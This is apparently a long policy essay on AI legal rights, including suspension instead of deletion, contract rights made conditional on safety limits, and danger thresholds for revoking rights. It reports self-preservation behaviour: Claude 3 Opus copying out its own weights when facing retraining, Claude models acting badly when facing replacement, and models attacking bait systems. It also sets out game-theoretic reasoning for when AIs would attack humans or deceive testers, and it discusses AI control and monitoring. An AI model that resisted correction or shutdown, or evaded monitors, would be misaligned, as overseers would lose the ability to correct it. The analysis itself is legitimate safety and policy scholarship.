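The guarantee also does less for a system whose goals have a deadline. If an AI is trying to corner a market this month, a promise to restart it next year is of almost no use to it. The guarantee also may not cover the outcome a system most tries to avoid, which could be a change to its goals. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) describes an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, was given information that further training would conflict with its existing values. In one version, it tried to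 copy out its own weights between 35 and 80 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent when it had no information about the new training. Its private reasoning included the concern that retraining would alter its values.

Sekatskaya concludes that threatening AI systems with destruction or modification teaches them to deceive, and proposes a social contract between humans and AI instead. She supports Alexander and Simon's general approach, but the experiment she relies on raises a difficulty for their scheme. They would allow compulsory retraining of dangerous AI persons, modeled on compulsory psychiatric treatment and subject to the strictest court scrutiny. A system that expects retraining has no guarantee that its present goals will survive the suspension. But if the law forbade retraining, many dangerous systems could never be safely restarted. Alexander and Simon hope to separate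 legitimate education from what Schwitzgebel calls brainwashing, but they do not say where the line falls. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) describe the underlying conflict as a general one between the danger of building unaligned systems and the danger of mistreating systems that merit moral concern.

Alexander and Simon leave the full safety argument to a companion paper, which they say will show that under certain conditions a rights regime is strictly safer than any other way of securing an off-switch. They also say that when survival is at stake, only the irrevocable rights of natural persons may reliably produce a cooperative equilibrium, an arrangement that neither side would gain by abandoning on its own. The October paper doesn't give the companion's title or list it in the references, and no public version appears to exist as of December 2026.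 For now, their claim that the law could permit suspension is much better supported than their claim that AI rights would make suspension easier to carry out.

### Anthropic's promise as a precedent

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), which promises to keep the company's model weights, lists safety first among its reasons. In tests, some Claude models took misaligned actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, but behaved in more worrying ways when testers left it no such option. This fits Alexander and Simon's idea that a fair procedure could reduce resistance, although the scenarios were fictional and did not test a legal guarantee.

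Anthropic also promised to interview models before retiring them and to record their preferences, but it did not promise to act on those preferences. In the pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement and asked the company to standardise the interviews. *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, a commentary on the announcement, praised the commitments for going further than anything its author had seen at other AI companies.

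Anthropic has since done more for one model, Claude Opus 3, than it had promised. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. It also gave the model a newsletter for its essays, because the model had asked for somewhere to publish. Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for every model, because the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number. Storing weights is much cheaper, and the company calls that part of its promise low-cost.

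Opus 3 tried to protect its weights in Greenblatt's experiment, but in its retirement interview it described itself as "at peace" with being retired. The two episodes suggest that retraining may provoke more resistance than retirement does, but they are weak evidence. Anthropic itself warns that the interview setting and a model's trust in the company can bias the answers.

This voluntary promise is a limited precedent for a legal guarantee because it has no appeal procedure and does not commit Anthropic to restarting any model. A guarantee would also have to cover a system's state, which might be a large and sensitive file after the system has accumulated years of memories.

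### Suspension without end, and copies that keep running

Alexander and Simon concede that a suspension that becomes permanent is equivalent to deletion. Their safeguard is periodic review, but the system can lose every review. If nobody finds a safe way to correct the port scheduler without damaging its autonomy, the government can meet its burden at every hearing for a century.

One of Alexander and Simon's own precedents shows how this might happen. In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the Supreme Court upheld a law that allowed the state to confine some sex offenders after they had served their sentences, because of what they might do in the future. Each order lasted at most a year, and the state could seek another when it expired. Alexander and Simon cite the case to show that American law sometimes detains people on predictions of danger, but it also shows that a formally temporary detention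 can last for life.

A statute could set a maximum shutdown period, after which the government would have to restart the system in some restricted form. Alexander and Simon mention letting a quarantined AI live in a virtual world of its choice if the risk of escape is low enough. Critics such as Bengio would object to any limit that forced people to restart a system they still believed to be dangerous. Without a limit, though, AI systems would have less reason to cooperate in return for a promise of restoration.

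Copies create the opposite problem, because suspending one system can leave the danger in place. If the scheduler had copied itself before the monitor acted, stopping the original would not protect anyone from the copy. A board could suspend identical copies together, much as health officials can quarantine everyone aboard a ship on evidence about a few passengers, but it could not locate every copy through a hearing.

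It is also unclear who would hold the right. After two years at liberty, the copy would have had different experiences from the suspended original, and each might claim to be the person the state recognised. *Strange Intelligence* (2026) observes that systems of individual rights need stable, countable persons, which beings able to divide and merge at will would not be. The right to a single, unified identity would be hard to apply to such beings.

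According to Alexander and Simon, Schwitzgebel rejects the view that an AI's life counts for less because someone could duplicate it. A critic who holds that view might say that deletion hardly matters if a backup exists. Alexander and Simon's own argument does not depend on duplication, because they assume only that pausing a system on its own hardware would not kill it. Their argument therefore also applies to the robot that nobody can back up. But that robot's existence would depend on a single machine in storage, and a warehouse fire would destroy it even though the law forbids deleting it.

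### When a recognised system turns dangerous

The criteria for personhood include moral alignment, yet Alexander and Simon hold that no state can revoke natural personhood. The law avoids this conflict for human beings because it ties personhood to an event such as birth, which nothing a person does later can undo. But moral alignment, a robust inclination to behave morally, is a trait that an AI could lose or might only have pretended to have.

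When the port scheduler tries to escape, a government lawyer could argue that the attempt shows its good inclinations were never robust. The lawyer could then claim that the state recognised it as a person by mistake, that it was always property, and that its operator may delete it. If a court agreed, personhood would be revocable in practice, and the finding of danger that should lead to quarantine would also remove the scheduler's protection from deletion. Other AI persons would then have a strong reason to hide their faults instead of reporting them.

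Alexander and Simon clearly intend an AI person that becomes dangerous to remain a person, as a dangerous human does, since they provide agents, hearings and trials for such cases. But the criteria alone do not explain why moral character should decide whether an AI is recognized as a person and then become irrelevant.

Lawmakers could settle the matter by making recognition final. They might then want an exception for fraud, as some countries have for naturalised citizens who lied in their applications. That exception could be very wide for AI persons, because one of safety researchers' biggest worries is a system that conceals its real goals throughout testing. Alternatively, lawmakers could drop moral alignment from the criteria, but the law would then give an irrevocable right to exist to systems that nobody had reason to trust.

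Under the bundle view of personhood in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, a government could withdraw the scheduler's status without pretending that it had never been a person. But the scheduler would know from the start that its protection could be revoked. If Alexander and Simon are right that only irrevocable rights would secure cooperation when survival is at stake, this approach gives up that cooperation, which is the benefit they most want.

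### Schwitzgebel's objection to obedient persons

Schwitzgebel (2026) defends AI rights. In his draft book *Humanlike*, he argues that anyone who creates artificial beings with humanlike moral standing should give them "both the capacity and inclination to rebel if mistreated". This is hard to reconcile with a mandatory off-switch.

He gives the reasoning in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*. He calls an AI safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match human goals. A person with proper self-respect cannot promise either, because its own interests will sometimes conflict with other people's and should sometimes take priority. To guarantee safety, a designer would have to create a person who values itself too little. An earlier draft, *Against Safety and Alignment* (2025), bases the objection on a duty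 to create persons with adequate self-respect. It also acknowledges the philosopher Steve Petersen's influential defence of AI servants. Other critics of Petersen have compared such servitude to slavery.

The objection holds even if the servant is happy. In *New Paper in Draft* (2025), Schwitzgebel describes Klara, the artificial companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who would gladly die to make the life of the girl she serves even slightly better. Klara ends up in a junkyard, content with her years of service. Schwitzgebel sees her contentment as part of the wrong, because her makers designed her to value herself so little.

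Alexander and Simon's AI persons are less submissive than Klara. Their criteria require moral principles and the ability to keep promises, and a moral agent can refuse an unjust order. Alexander and Simon also reject training systems to want shutdown, citing Schwitzgebel's view that designing persons to value their lives lightly "arguably makes things worse, not better". Even so, their AI persons would live under continuous monitoring and would have to report their own dangerous tendencies, and no free adult human has to accept either. Because a suspension is easy to reverse, the law has a reason to suspend an AI more readily than it would detain a human, but reversibility gives it no reason to inspect an AI's thoughts.

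Schwitzgebel also warns in *Debatable AI Persons* that giving full liberty to AI systems that might be persons would substantially increase existential risk if they developed goals that threatened humanity. He writes that people might owe them this liberty if they were certainly persons, but have much less reason to accept the danger when they only might be. In *Humanlike*, he advises creating as few systems as possible whose moral standing would be open to such radical disagreement.

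If someone builds an AI person anyway, Schwitzgebel's view conflicts with Alexander and Simon's over how it should respond to being suspended by mistake. Suppose the monitor misreads a routine backup and stops the port scheduler. Alexander and Simon would have the scheduler submit and let its lawyer protest. A system with the inclination Schwitzgebel recommends might see repeated mistakes of this kind as mistreatment and resist the next suspension, so the port's engineers could no longer rely on being able to switch it off.

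## Can an AI's contract and property rights depend on its keeping to safety limits?

Salib and Goldstein think the law should give certain AI systems private-law rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs, but only while the systems refrain from building up the power to harm people. They propose these rights as a safety measure, so their argument does not depend on whether an AI is conscious or deserves them. An AI that trades with people has something to lose, so people can punish it without shutting it down, and it has its own reasons to avoid conflict.

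The difficulty is that people would also judge whether the AI had kept to the limits. If the AI expected to lose its rights however it behaved, it would gain nothing by keeping to the limits.

### Why both sides might attack

Salib and Goldstein model two players, "humans" and "AIs", with illustrative payoffs. Each player can attack the other or ignore it. For humans, attacking includes shutting AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely. For AIs, it means anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals. An attacker would try to win permanently, because an opponent that survived could strike back.

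| | Humans attack | Humans ignore AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore humans | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, AIs get a payoff of 1,000 by attacking too and 0 by doing nothing. If humans don't attack, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. AIs do better by attacking in both cases, and the same is true for humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

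The model applies to AIs of moderate power, which have some chance of escaping human control but could lose a fight with people. People can switch off a weaker system. A much stronger one might have nothing to fear or gain from people, and Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain it.

In their view, current law makes the dilemma worse. A company that replaces a misaligned system gets all the benefit, while everyone bears the risk that the system will fight back. Imposing legal duties on AIs would not help by itself, because a fine would not deter a system that already expects people to switch it off.

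All this follows from the payoffs, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the real payoffs might be different, such as ones that lead each side to prefer cooperating as long as the other does. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to resolve. The model shows how rational parties could end up in a conflict that neither wants, but it is not evidence that such a conflict is likely.

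### Why a bare right against shutdown might not hold

Suppose the law forbade people to needlessly shut down, delete or reprogram an AI, but let its owner direct all its work. Salib and Goldstein assume that if the AI obeyed under these conditions, its payoff would be 1,500 and humans' would be 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 by fighting, and humans would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone, so neither would have a reason to change course and they would stay at peace. If people stopped exploiting the AI out of kindness, they would be less safe, because it could then gain 5,000 by attacking them.

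A small change in the payoffs would also end this peace. The right works by moving some of the humans' 5,000 to the AI. The AI needs more than 1,000 to prefer obeying, and humans need to keep more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the AI, so the total must exceed 4,000. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would give both sides enough.

The other problem is credibility. Every protection for the AI requires humans to give something up, so the AI would expect them to withdraw the protection once they had to give up too much. Growing AI capabilities make this worse. People who think AIs will be stronger than humans next year have a reason to attack this year, and the AIs can see that coming. Scholars of international relations call this the Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens.

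This is a serious objection to any scheme that relies on a right to exist, including Alexander and Simon's, but it is weaker against a right to be stored than against a right to keep running. Storing an AI is cheap, so people would have less reason to break a promise to do it, though storage is also worth less to an AI with goals to pursue.

Salib and Goldstein argue that protection from shutdown is not enough on its own. In episode 44 of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Filan asked Salib whether an AI could own property while a company still controlled its weights and sold access to it. Salib replied that the right to make bargains means little if a company may direct all of an AI's time, and that the package of rights would probably include an entitlement not to be simply turned off, much as people have a claim for wrongful death. The developer could therefore no longer shut the AI down on its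 own authority, but a public authority could still do so, since Salib also said that shutdown would remain available as the most extreme penalty.

### How trade could change the incentives

Humans and AIs could not solve the problem by signing a contract not to destroy each other, because the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it. They could still make ordinary contracts. The port scheduler might plan routes for a shipping line in return for computing time for its own projects. If the shipping line took the plans and withheld the computing time, the scheduler could sue.

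In the model, each side gains 3 from a deal that both honour. Without enforceable contracts, a party that takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5, and the other gets 0. When contracts are enforceable, damages and legal costs leave each side with 2 after a breach, so neither gains by cheating.

People and AIs can trade repeatedly, each gaining 3 per round, whereas a successful attack yields 5,000 only once. After 1,667 rounds each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. This count values later gains as much as earlier ones. The argument requires that neither side know when the last round will come, because a known end date would give both a reason to attack before it.

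The model may overstate how secure peace is, because Salib and Goldstein assume that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, whatever it earned earlier. An AI that had already earned 5,001 would therefore lose by attacking. A real attacker might well keep its savings, in which case only the prospect of future trade would restrain it. A long peaceful record would then help only by leading both sides to expect peace to continue.

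Trade also does not rule out war. If one side expects an attack, its best response is still to attack, so both peace and war are stable. The more an AI expects to earn from future trade, the higher the risk of a human attack it will tolerate before attacking first. By a rough calculation from the model's payoffs, an AI that expected to earn 5,001 from trade would attack if it thought there was even a 0.2 percent chance that humans were about to do so. If it expected 6,000, it would keep trading until it thought an attack more likely than not. At 10,000, it would trade even if it put the chance of an attack at 80 percent.

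Salib and Goldstein suggest reducing the suspicion by granting AIs rights early, while people could still take everything the AIs produce. Giving up some of that value would be a costly signal, which people would send only if they meant to cooperate.

They also cite evidence that trade discourages violence among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. These findings make the general idea more believable, but they come from groups with similar abilities and needs, and neither side had reason to think the other would soon stop needing it.

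### How much risk of revocation could an AI accept?

The figure of 1,667 rounds assumes that the AI keeps its rights throughout. Salib and Goldstein do not calculate what happens if it might lose them, but their payoffs make the sum easy. Suppose that after each round there is a chance *p* that people revoke the AI's rights without good reason, and that it gets nothing from then on. On average it will complete 1/*p* rounds, so trade is worth 3/*p* to it. Trade beats a successful attack only if

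3/*p* > 5,000, which means *p* < 0.0006, or 0.06 percent.

At a risk of 0.1 percent per round, the AI can expect only 3,000 from trade and does better by attacking. At 0.01 percent it can expect 30,000.

A limit of 0.06 percent may be less strict than it sounds, depending on how long the AI takes to earn its 3.

| Length of one round | Highest acceptable risk per year | Average time before revocation at that risk |
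|---|---|---|
| A day | about 20% | 4.6 years |
| A week | about 3% | 32 years |
| A month | about 0.7% | 139 years |
| A year | 0.06% | 1,667 years |

The less an AI earns in a year compared with what it could seize by force, the more reliable the government's promises need to be. An AI that trades profitably every day could tolerate a fairly unreliable government, but if it took a year to earn that same daily profit, it would need a promise more dependable than any government has ever made.

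By the same calculation, if an AI discounts by more than 0.06 percent per round, even endless trade is worth less to it than 5,000. Salib and Goldstein are therefore mistaken when they say in a footnote that including discounting would generally just mean that more rounds were needed. That is true only if the discounting is very mild. A risk of revocation affects the AI's calculation in the same way as a discount rate, and the two add together.

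#### Revocation at will and revocation for misconduct

If the transport ministry could cancel the port scheduler's rights whenever it thought this would be in the public interest, the scheduler could lose them because of elections, budget cuts, lobbying by rival firms or public panic about AI. It could not reduce any of these risks by behaving well, so a power meant to make it keep to its safety limits would give it no reason to do so.

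Now suppose the ministry must first prove to an independent court that the scheduler broke a stated rule, for example by secretly buying processors. A scheduler that keeps the rules can lose its rights only if the court makes a mistake or the government ignores its own law, so it now has a good reason to comply. The ministry can still have the system switched off.

Salib and Goldstein's proposed condition is of this second kind, since it depends on what the AI does with its resources. But elsewhere they make revocation sound much easier. In reply to the worry that people might be unable to take AI rights back, they say that after a frightening attack humans would probably unite against sharing the world with AIs, and that the rights would not stop them. They add that because people would have granted the rights for safety, overriding them for safety would have "lower moral stakes".

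That may reassure people, but it ought to worry an AI that has done nothing wrong, because it could lose everything because of what another system did. The easier it is for people to override all AI rights at once, the less each AI gains by behaving well. An emergency power limited to suspension would do less damage. If the authorities suspended every system for the equivalent of 100 rounds and then restarted the innocent ones with their property intact, each of those would lose 300 instead of all its future gains.

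Treating humanity as a single player hides another risk, which is that people who profit from seizing property may do so even when the trade they destroy is worth far more to their country. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which used the threat of prosecution to extract money from wealthy Jewish merchants. Its victims had to surrender all their assets, and foreign merchants became reluctant to do business in Portugal. The country as a whole lost, but the Inquisition kept the money. Salib and Goldstein use the case to show why traders need protection from threats, but it also illustrates the risk from people who profit from seizures. Whoever decides that an AI has broken its conditions should therefore have no share in the fine or the confiscated property.

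### What an AI would have to accept

Salib and Goldstein would withhold from AIs three rights that people usually enjoy. An AI would have no right to improve itself, because a sudden jump in its abilities could frighten people into attacking it. It would have no right to reproduce, because its copies might soon outnumber humanity. It would not have broad privacy rights, because it could develop dangerous abilities in secret, and two sides that misjudge each other's strength are more likely to fight. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on political rights. Foreign companies and immigrants can have secure contracts and property without a vote.

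An AI with these rights would also have duties. It might need human oversight before improving its own abilities, and the law might forbid it to buy weapons or political influence. To make violations easier to detect, regulators could require it to log how it used its computing power, cooperate with monitoring and hand over copies of its weights. In the port example, the scheduler could spend its earnings on almost any harmless projects, but it would have to record them. If the log showed that it was designing a faster version of itself, the regulator could step in before the new version existed.

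This is far less supervision than many safety researchers want. Filan asked Salib about AI control, which means techniques for keeping an AI system safe even if it is trying to cause harm, such as having a second AI check the first one's code before it runs. Salib answered that using control to make a misaligned AI do only what its owner wants would count as an attack in the model, because it takes away everything the AI might gain from peace. He would use some of the same tools as a kind of law enforcement, to detect particular violations. The monitoring would have to be strict enough to deter violations, but not so strict that the AI would be better off outside the law. He did not claim to know whether any real monitoring system could meet both conditions.

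Salib told Filan that safety tests are dangerous in the same way as today's property regime if the only alternative to release is shutdown or retraining. An AI with unwelcome goals then has every reason to deceive the testers. Salib suggested using test results to decide which duties an AI has. For example, a system with an unusual interest in making paperclips could still have contract rights but might have to report how it used its raw metal.

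That would remove much of the reason to cheat, but not for the systems that matter most. Salib accepted that people could not cooperate with an AI that valued human suffering above all else. Testers would have to stop such a system from getting out, so it would have the strongest reason to hide its values.

### How large should the penalties be?

Courts usually set damages by the harm done, but an AI that secretly gathers power may harm nobody until it is too late to stop it. Salib and Goldstein would instead base the penalty on how useful the violation was to an AI trying to become ungovernable. They expect such penalties to look severe by human standards, and they warn that excessive penalties could make peaceful trade impossible.

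Using the model's payoffs, suppose the port scheduler expects to earn 10,000 from future trade. Secretly buying processors would be worth 300 to it, and the regulator would have a 20 percent chance of catching it. A fine must exceed 1,500 to deter the purchase, because a 20 percent chance of losing 1,500 is an expected loss of 300. But a fine above 5,000 would leave the scheduler expecting less than 5,000, and it would then do better by attacking than by paying. A fine between 1,500 and 5,000 would therefore work.

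If the chance of detection falls to 5 percent, the fine has to exceed 6,000, and no workable fine is left. The same happens if the scheduler expects only 6,000 from trade, because any fine over 1,000 would provoke an attack. Heavy penalties are therefore safest against an AI that expects to gain a lot from trade, and good monitoring reduces the need for them.

An AI might not have enough money to pay. Salib pointed out to Filan that the law need not let an AI declare bankruptcy, so a court could make it pay over many years out of its future earnings. But a debt that consumed everything the AI would ever earn would have the same effect as taking away its rights.

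This problem is most extreme with shutdown. Once an AI knows the authorities have caught it and intend to delete it, it has nothing left to lose, and its incentives are the same as before it had rights. The threat of deletion may deter an AI from breaking the rules, but it gives an AI that has already broken them no reason to surrender.

Suspension would leave the scheduler a reason to submit. If the penalty were a shutdown lasting 100 rounds followed by a certain restart, the scheduler would lose 300 in missed trade and would do better to submit as long as it had more than 5,000 still to come. The law would also need to provide for its affairs during the shutdown, and a trustee could hold its money and settle its contracts. Suspension would not help with a system that nobody could ever safely restart, so the off-switch would have to work on such a system without its cooperation.

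### Would people still have anything to sell?

Trade can keep the peace only while both sides gain from it. AIs could buy land, energy and machines from people for a time, but Salib and Goldstein accept that this incentive would end once AIs owned those resources. In the long run, trade would continue only if AIs wanted human labour, and Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to become more efficient than people at every task AIs value.

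Their answer relies on comparative advantage, the principle that you can benefit from hiring someone who is worse at a job than you are. They imagine an AI whose main goal is to discover prime numbers. It is better than any human at maintaining its own servers, but it can't use the processor time it spends steering a repair robot to find primes. It may therefore hire a human technician and give her something it can easily produce in return, such as the formula for a vaccine.

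An AI gains from employing a human technician only if the technician does not use up whatever the AI is short of. People do not need advanced chips to live, so an AI that is short of chips can still gain from employing them. But people do need energy, and an AI short of energy would do better to take it all and, in Salib and Goldstein's words, "let humans starve in the dark".

Filan raised two more difficulties. Comparative advantage guarantees that hiring a human makes sense at some wage, but that wage could be too low to live on. It might also take more effort to explain a job to a human than to do it. If the prime-seeking AI needed two hours of processor time to repair a server and three to explain the repair to a technician, it would never hire her. Salib agreed that either could happen, and that wages would collapse if too many people competed for the few jobs left.

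Salib argued that peace requires only that neither side can see an end to profitable trade in the near future, not certainty that human labour will keep its value. Filan asked whether people should then avoid investigating whether trade will stay profitable. Salib thought that on balance it was better to know, because humans and AIs could use the law to steer towards conditions in which it did. But a peace that depends on nobody being able to predict the end of profitable trade will not last if AIs become good at economic forecasting.

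To try to preserve some human jobs, Salib and Goldstein suggest a law forbidding AIs to become better at certain tasks that people still do more efficiently. People would then go without any cheaper or better services the AIs could have provided.

### Could wealth buy the power to attack?

An AI with money could buy chips, weapons or influence. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could make matters worse if an AI of moderate power used its earnings to become so strong that it no longer feared people or needed them. It might trade peacefully for years and then attack when people had no chance of winning. Filan raised a version of this worry with Salib, who told him to be "medium worried".

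Salib and Goldstein's main defence is that rights cannot make such a conflict more likely, because in their model a moderately powerful AI without rights is practically certain to attack. At worst, rights would delay the war and make it more destructive. This defence depends on the first table being right. If the port's engineers could have contained the scheduler for another ten years, giving it an income would have created a new danger.

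Salib and Goldstein would reply that a system people can reliably contain has low power, and that some extra money would make little difference to it. But people may be unable to tell whether they are dealing with such a system. Salib and Goldstein admit that it will be hard to know when AIs of moderate power are about to arrive, and they recommend granting rights too early rather than too late. Mistakes are hardest to avoid, and matter most, when a system is close to the line between low and moderate power.

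Salib also argued that an AI would not necessarily attack just because it could win. He told Filan that the United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources without serious military resistance, but generally prefers to buy the country's coffee. The comparison shows that a stronger party may choose trade when war would leave it worse off. It is less useful for predicting what an AI would do if it could produce the goods more cheaply itself.

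A better off-switch would make trade more attractive compared with attacking. Salib and Goldstein point out that even a switch that worked only some of the time would make attacking less attractive. Using their payoffs, suppose a switch would stop an attack 40 percent of the time, leaving the AI with nothing when it did. An attack would then be worth 3,000 on average instead of 5,000, and the AI could accept a revocation risk of up to 0.1 percent per round instead of 0.06 percent. If the switch worked 90 percent of the time, an attack would be worth only 500 on average, and the acceptable risk would rise to 0.6 percent.

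Reliable shutdown and secure rights can therefore support each other if people do not use the switch carelessly. Other AIs would learn from each unjustified shutdown that the risk of revocation was higher than they had thought. If a more reliable switch made officials much quicker to use it, the extra revocations could cancel out its benefit.

Salib and Goldstein also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs ever took over. They compare it to the nuclear weapons each side kept for retaliation during the Cold War. It might deter an AI that needed chips more than people do, but setting it off by accident in peacetime would cause enormous damage.

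### Other ways to attach conditions

An AI can hold some private-law rights without others. On the bundle view in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Salib and Goldstein's package of contract and property rights, without a right to reproduce, is one possible combination. A court could also remove a single right, much as a lawyer can lose his licence and keep his property. It might stop the port scheduler from buying processors but let it continue selling its work.

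A partial loss like this does less damage to the scheduler's incentives. If the ban cut its gain from 3 to 2 per round, trade would become worth more than a successful attack after 2,500 rounds instead of 1,667. But if governments can easily remove parts of an AI's legal status, the AI may see that status as insecure. Selective penalties still need independent courts and clear rules about which right an AI loses for which offence.

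Lawmakers could also grant rights in stages. A new system might begin with small contracts under close supervision, and gain the right to own more property after several years of good conduct. A mistake about a new system would do people less harm, and a mistaken finding against an established one could move it down a stage without ending its rights. But a new AI would have the least to lose when people know least about it. A system that planned to betray people would also have reason to behave well until it reached the top stage.

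An informal proposal would treat an AI more like a contractor. It would choose its clients and keep much of what it earned. On the job it would be corrigible, meaning it would accept correction and do what the client asked. If it objected, it could quit but not sabotage the work. An independent oversight body would hold its weights in a vault, and neither the developer nor the AI could secretly edit them or copy them out. The AI could read most of the internet but would face limits on what it sent. Nobody could delete it or halt its core system without due process, and it would keep running even if it earned nothing.

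The vault would prevent copying directly, whereas Salib and Goldstein rely mainly on the threat of penalties. Unlike their scheme, the promise to keep an unemployed AI running would give it a reason to stay peaceful after its labour lost its value. But people would be paying for something that brought them no return, and Salib and Goldstein expect people to break promises of that kind.

Either arrangement would also have to give companies a reason to build such systems. Salib told Filan that if a law simply freed every AI above a certain level of ability, developers might stop short of that level or move to another country. He suggested that an AI could pay its developer perhaps 15 or 20 percent of its revenue until investors had received a capped return. The contractor proposal has a similar cap, plus a time limit so that a developer who kept the accounts could not extend the debt indefinitely.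 These payments would reduce the AI's gains from peace. If it gave up 15 percent of its gain of 3 per round, it would need 1,961 rounds to pass 5,000, and could accept a revocation risk of only 0.051 percent.

The contractor proposal does not settle how to keep the oversight body fair. That body would hold the AI's weights, tax its earnings and enforce the rules on updates. The AI could not switch to another overseer while the body held its weights, so the value of its contracts and savings would depend heavily on how often the body halted systems that had done nothing wrong.

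## What evidence of danger should suspend or end an AI's rights?

An oversight body that can halt an AI system needs a rule for when to do so. One option is a trigger finding, an official finding of danger that suspends or ends the system's rights. No country makes such findings about AI rights, but OpenAI and Anthropic already make formal findings about how dangerous their own models are. Their experience in 2026 shows how hard it would be to make a system's rights depend on such a finding.

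### What the finding must specify

If the statute protecting the container port's scheduler let a regulator withdraw the scheduler's rights for being "dangerous" without defining the word, the scheduler's lawyer would not know what she had to disprove. A usable statute would specify which abilities or conduct count, such as being able to break into other ports' computers or having tried to. It would also specify who decides, how sure that person must be, and whether the regulator could then cut off the scheduler's internet access, suspend it, cancel its contracts or delete it.

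Drafters could easily forget to include a way for a system to regain its rights. An attempted break-in may have a cause that engineers can find and correct, but a company that has already replaced the scheduler has no reason to pay them to look for it. Alexander and Simon suggest that existing precedents might justify requiring the government to commit resources each year to research aimed at returning quarantined systems to society. Without such a requirement, repeated reviews could find that no fix exists because nobody has tried to develop one.

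### Thresholds that developers already use

OpenAI judges severe risks under its Preparedness Framework policy. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's announcement *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) named GPT-6 Astra as the first model at this level.

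Astra scored 100 percent on a test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model's training data might have included the test material, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently. Astra did much better on it than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra also broke out of a hardened web browser and went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of a hardened operating system.

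OpenAI used two standards of proof for its model Astra. In August, it announced only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it gathered evidence and strengthened its safeguards. In September, it concluded that Astra met the threshold but, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), still released it on 3 September with stronger protections. A rights statute could borrow the two standards, letting a regulator suspend a system briefly on a real possibility of danger but requiring much firmer evidence for anything longer. "Cannot rule out" would be a poor standard for a long suspension, because hardly any capable system could be shown to be unable to cause harm.

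Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 for known kinds of weapon and CB-2 for novel ones. gentic.news, a small AI news site, reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and applied the protections for both levels anyway. The site argues that setting a threshold at the final, catastrophic ability makes evaluators more likely to conclude that a model hasn't crossed it, and that intermediate warning levels would correct this. That seems right, because nobody can safely let a model help make a new pathogen to see whether it succeeds, so the evidence will nearly always fall short of the threshold.

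These thresholds govern how a company releases a model and with what safeguards. They don't affect rights, because the models have none. In each case the developer decides whether its own model has crossed the threshold, and it can also rewrite the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a site that tracks company policies, records that CB-2 used to cover help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. To meet the new version, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this change a clarification, though the new test looks harder to meet.

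If an AI's rights depended on a threshold for evidence of danger, whoever could reword that threshold could revoke every system's rights at will, or shield a profitable system from revocation. A legislature or regulator would need to write the threshold, and the developer should not decide whether a system has met it.

### Being able to cause harm and trying to

Both companies' thresholds measure what a model can do. OpenAI also tested what its models would try to do, and the models ranked in the opposite order. It gave them the hardest tasks from a hacking test and set up nearby security systems as bait, to see whether they would attack those instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates as High, one level below Critical, tried to attack the bait in 56 percent of runs. Astra never did. A statute that revoked rights for dangerous ability would have applied to Astra but not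 to Sol, and one that revoked them for dangerous conduct would have applied only to Sol.

OpenAI ran this test in a simulation, without its usual safeguards, and had told the models to develop attacks, so a score of zero there does not show how Astra would behave in other settings. The Hugging Face attack still supports the same distinction. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) treats the attack and the early evidence about Astra as separate developments, and Astra took no part in the attack. OpenAI had not designated any of the models involved as Critical, so a trigger based only on that level would have missed them.

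The law seldom locks people up just for being able to cause harm. A chemist who knows how to make nerve gas remains free, though the state may control her access to the ingredients. Quarantine is an exception, since it confines people who may have done nothing wrong. By analogy, dangerous ability would usually justify limits on an AI system's tools and internet access. It would justify suspension only if those limits were unreliable and a single attempt might be catastrophic.

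Ability is also an awkward ground for revoking rights because it tends to grow with each generation of models. A fixed threshold would eventually strip rights from every advanced system, including those whose cooperation people most needed. A system would also struggle to regain its rights if losing the dangerous ability meant losing knowledge it used for its work. Part of the danger comes from other people. OpenAI separates the risk that criminals will use Astra from the risk that Astra will act without permission, and controls on users are a more natural response to criminal use than revoking a system's rights.

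California law already comes close to defining dangerous conduct by an AI. According to *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), the "critical safety incidents" listed in the state's SB 53 include a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation and materially increases catastrophic risk. Excluding evaluations avoids penalising a system for deception its testers provoked, but it also means waiting until the system deceives people outside a test.

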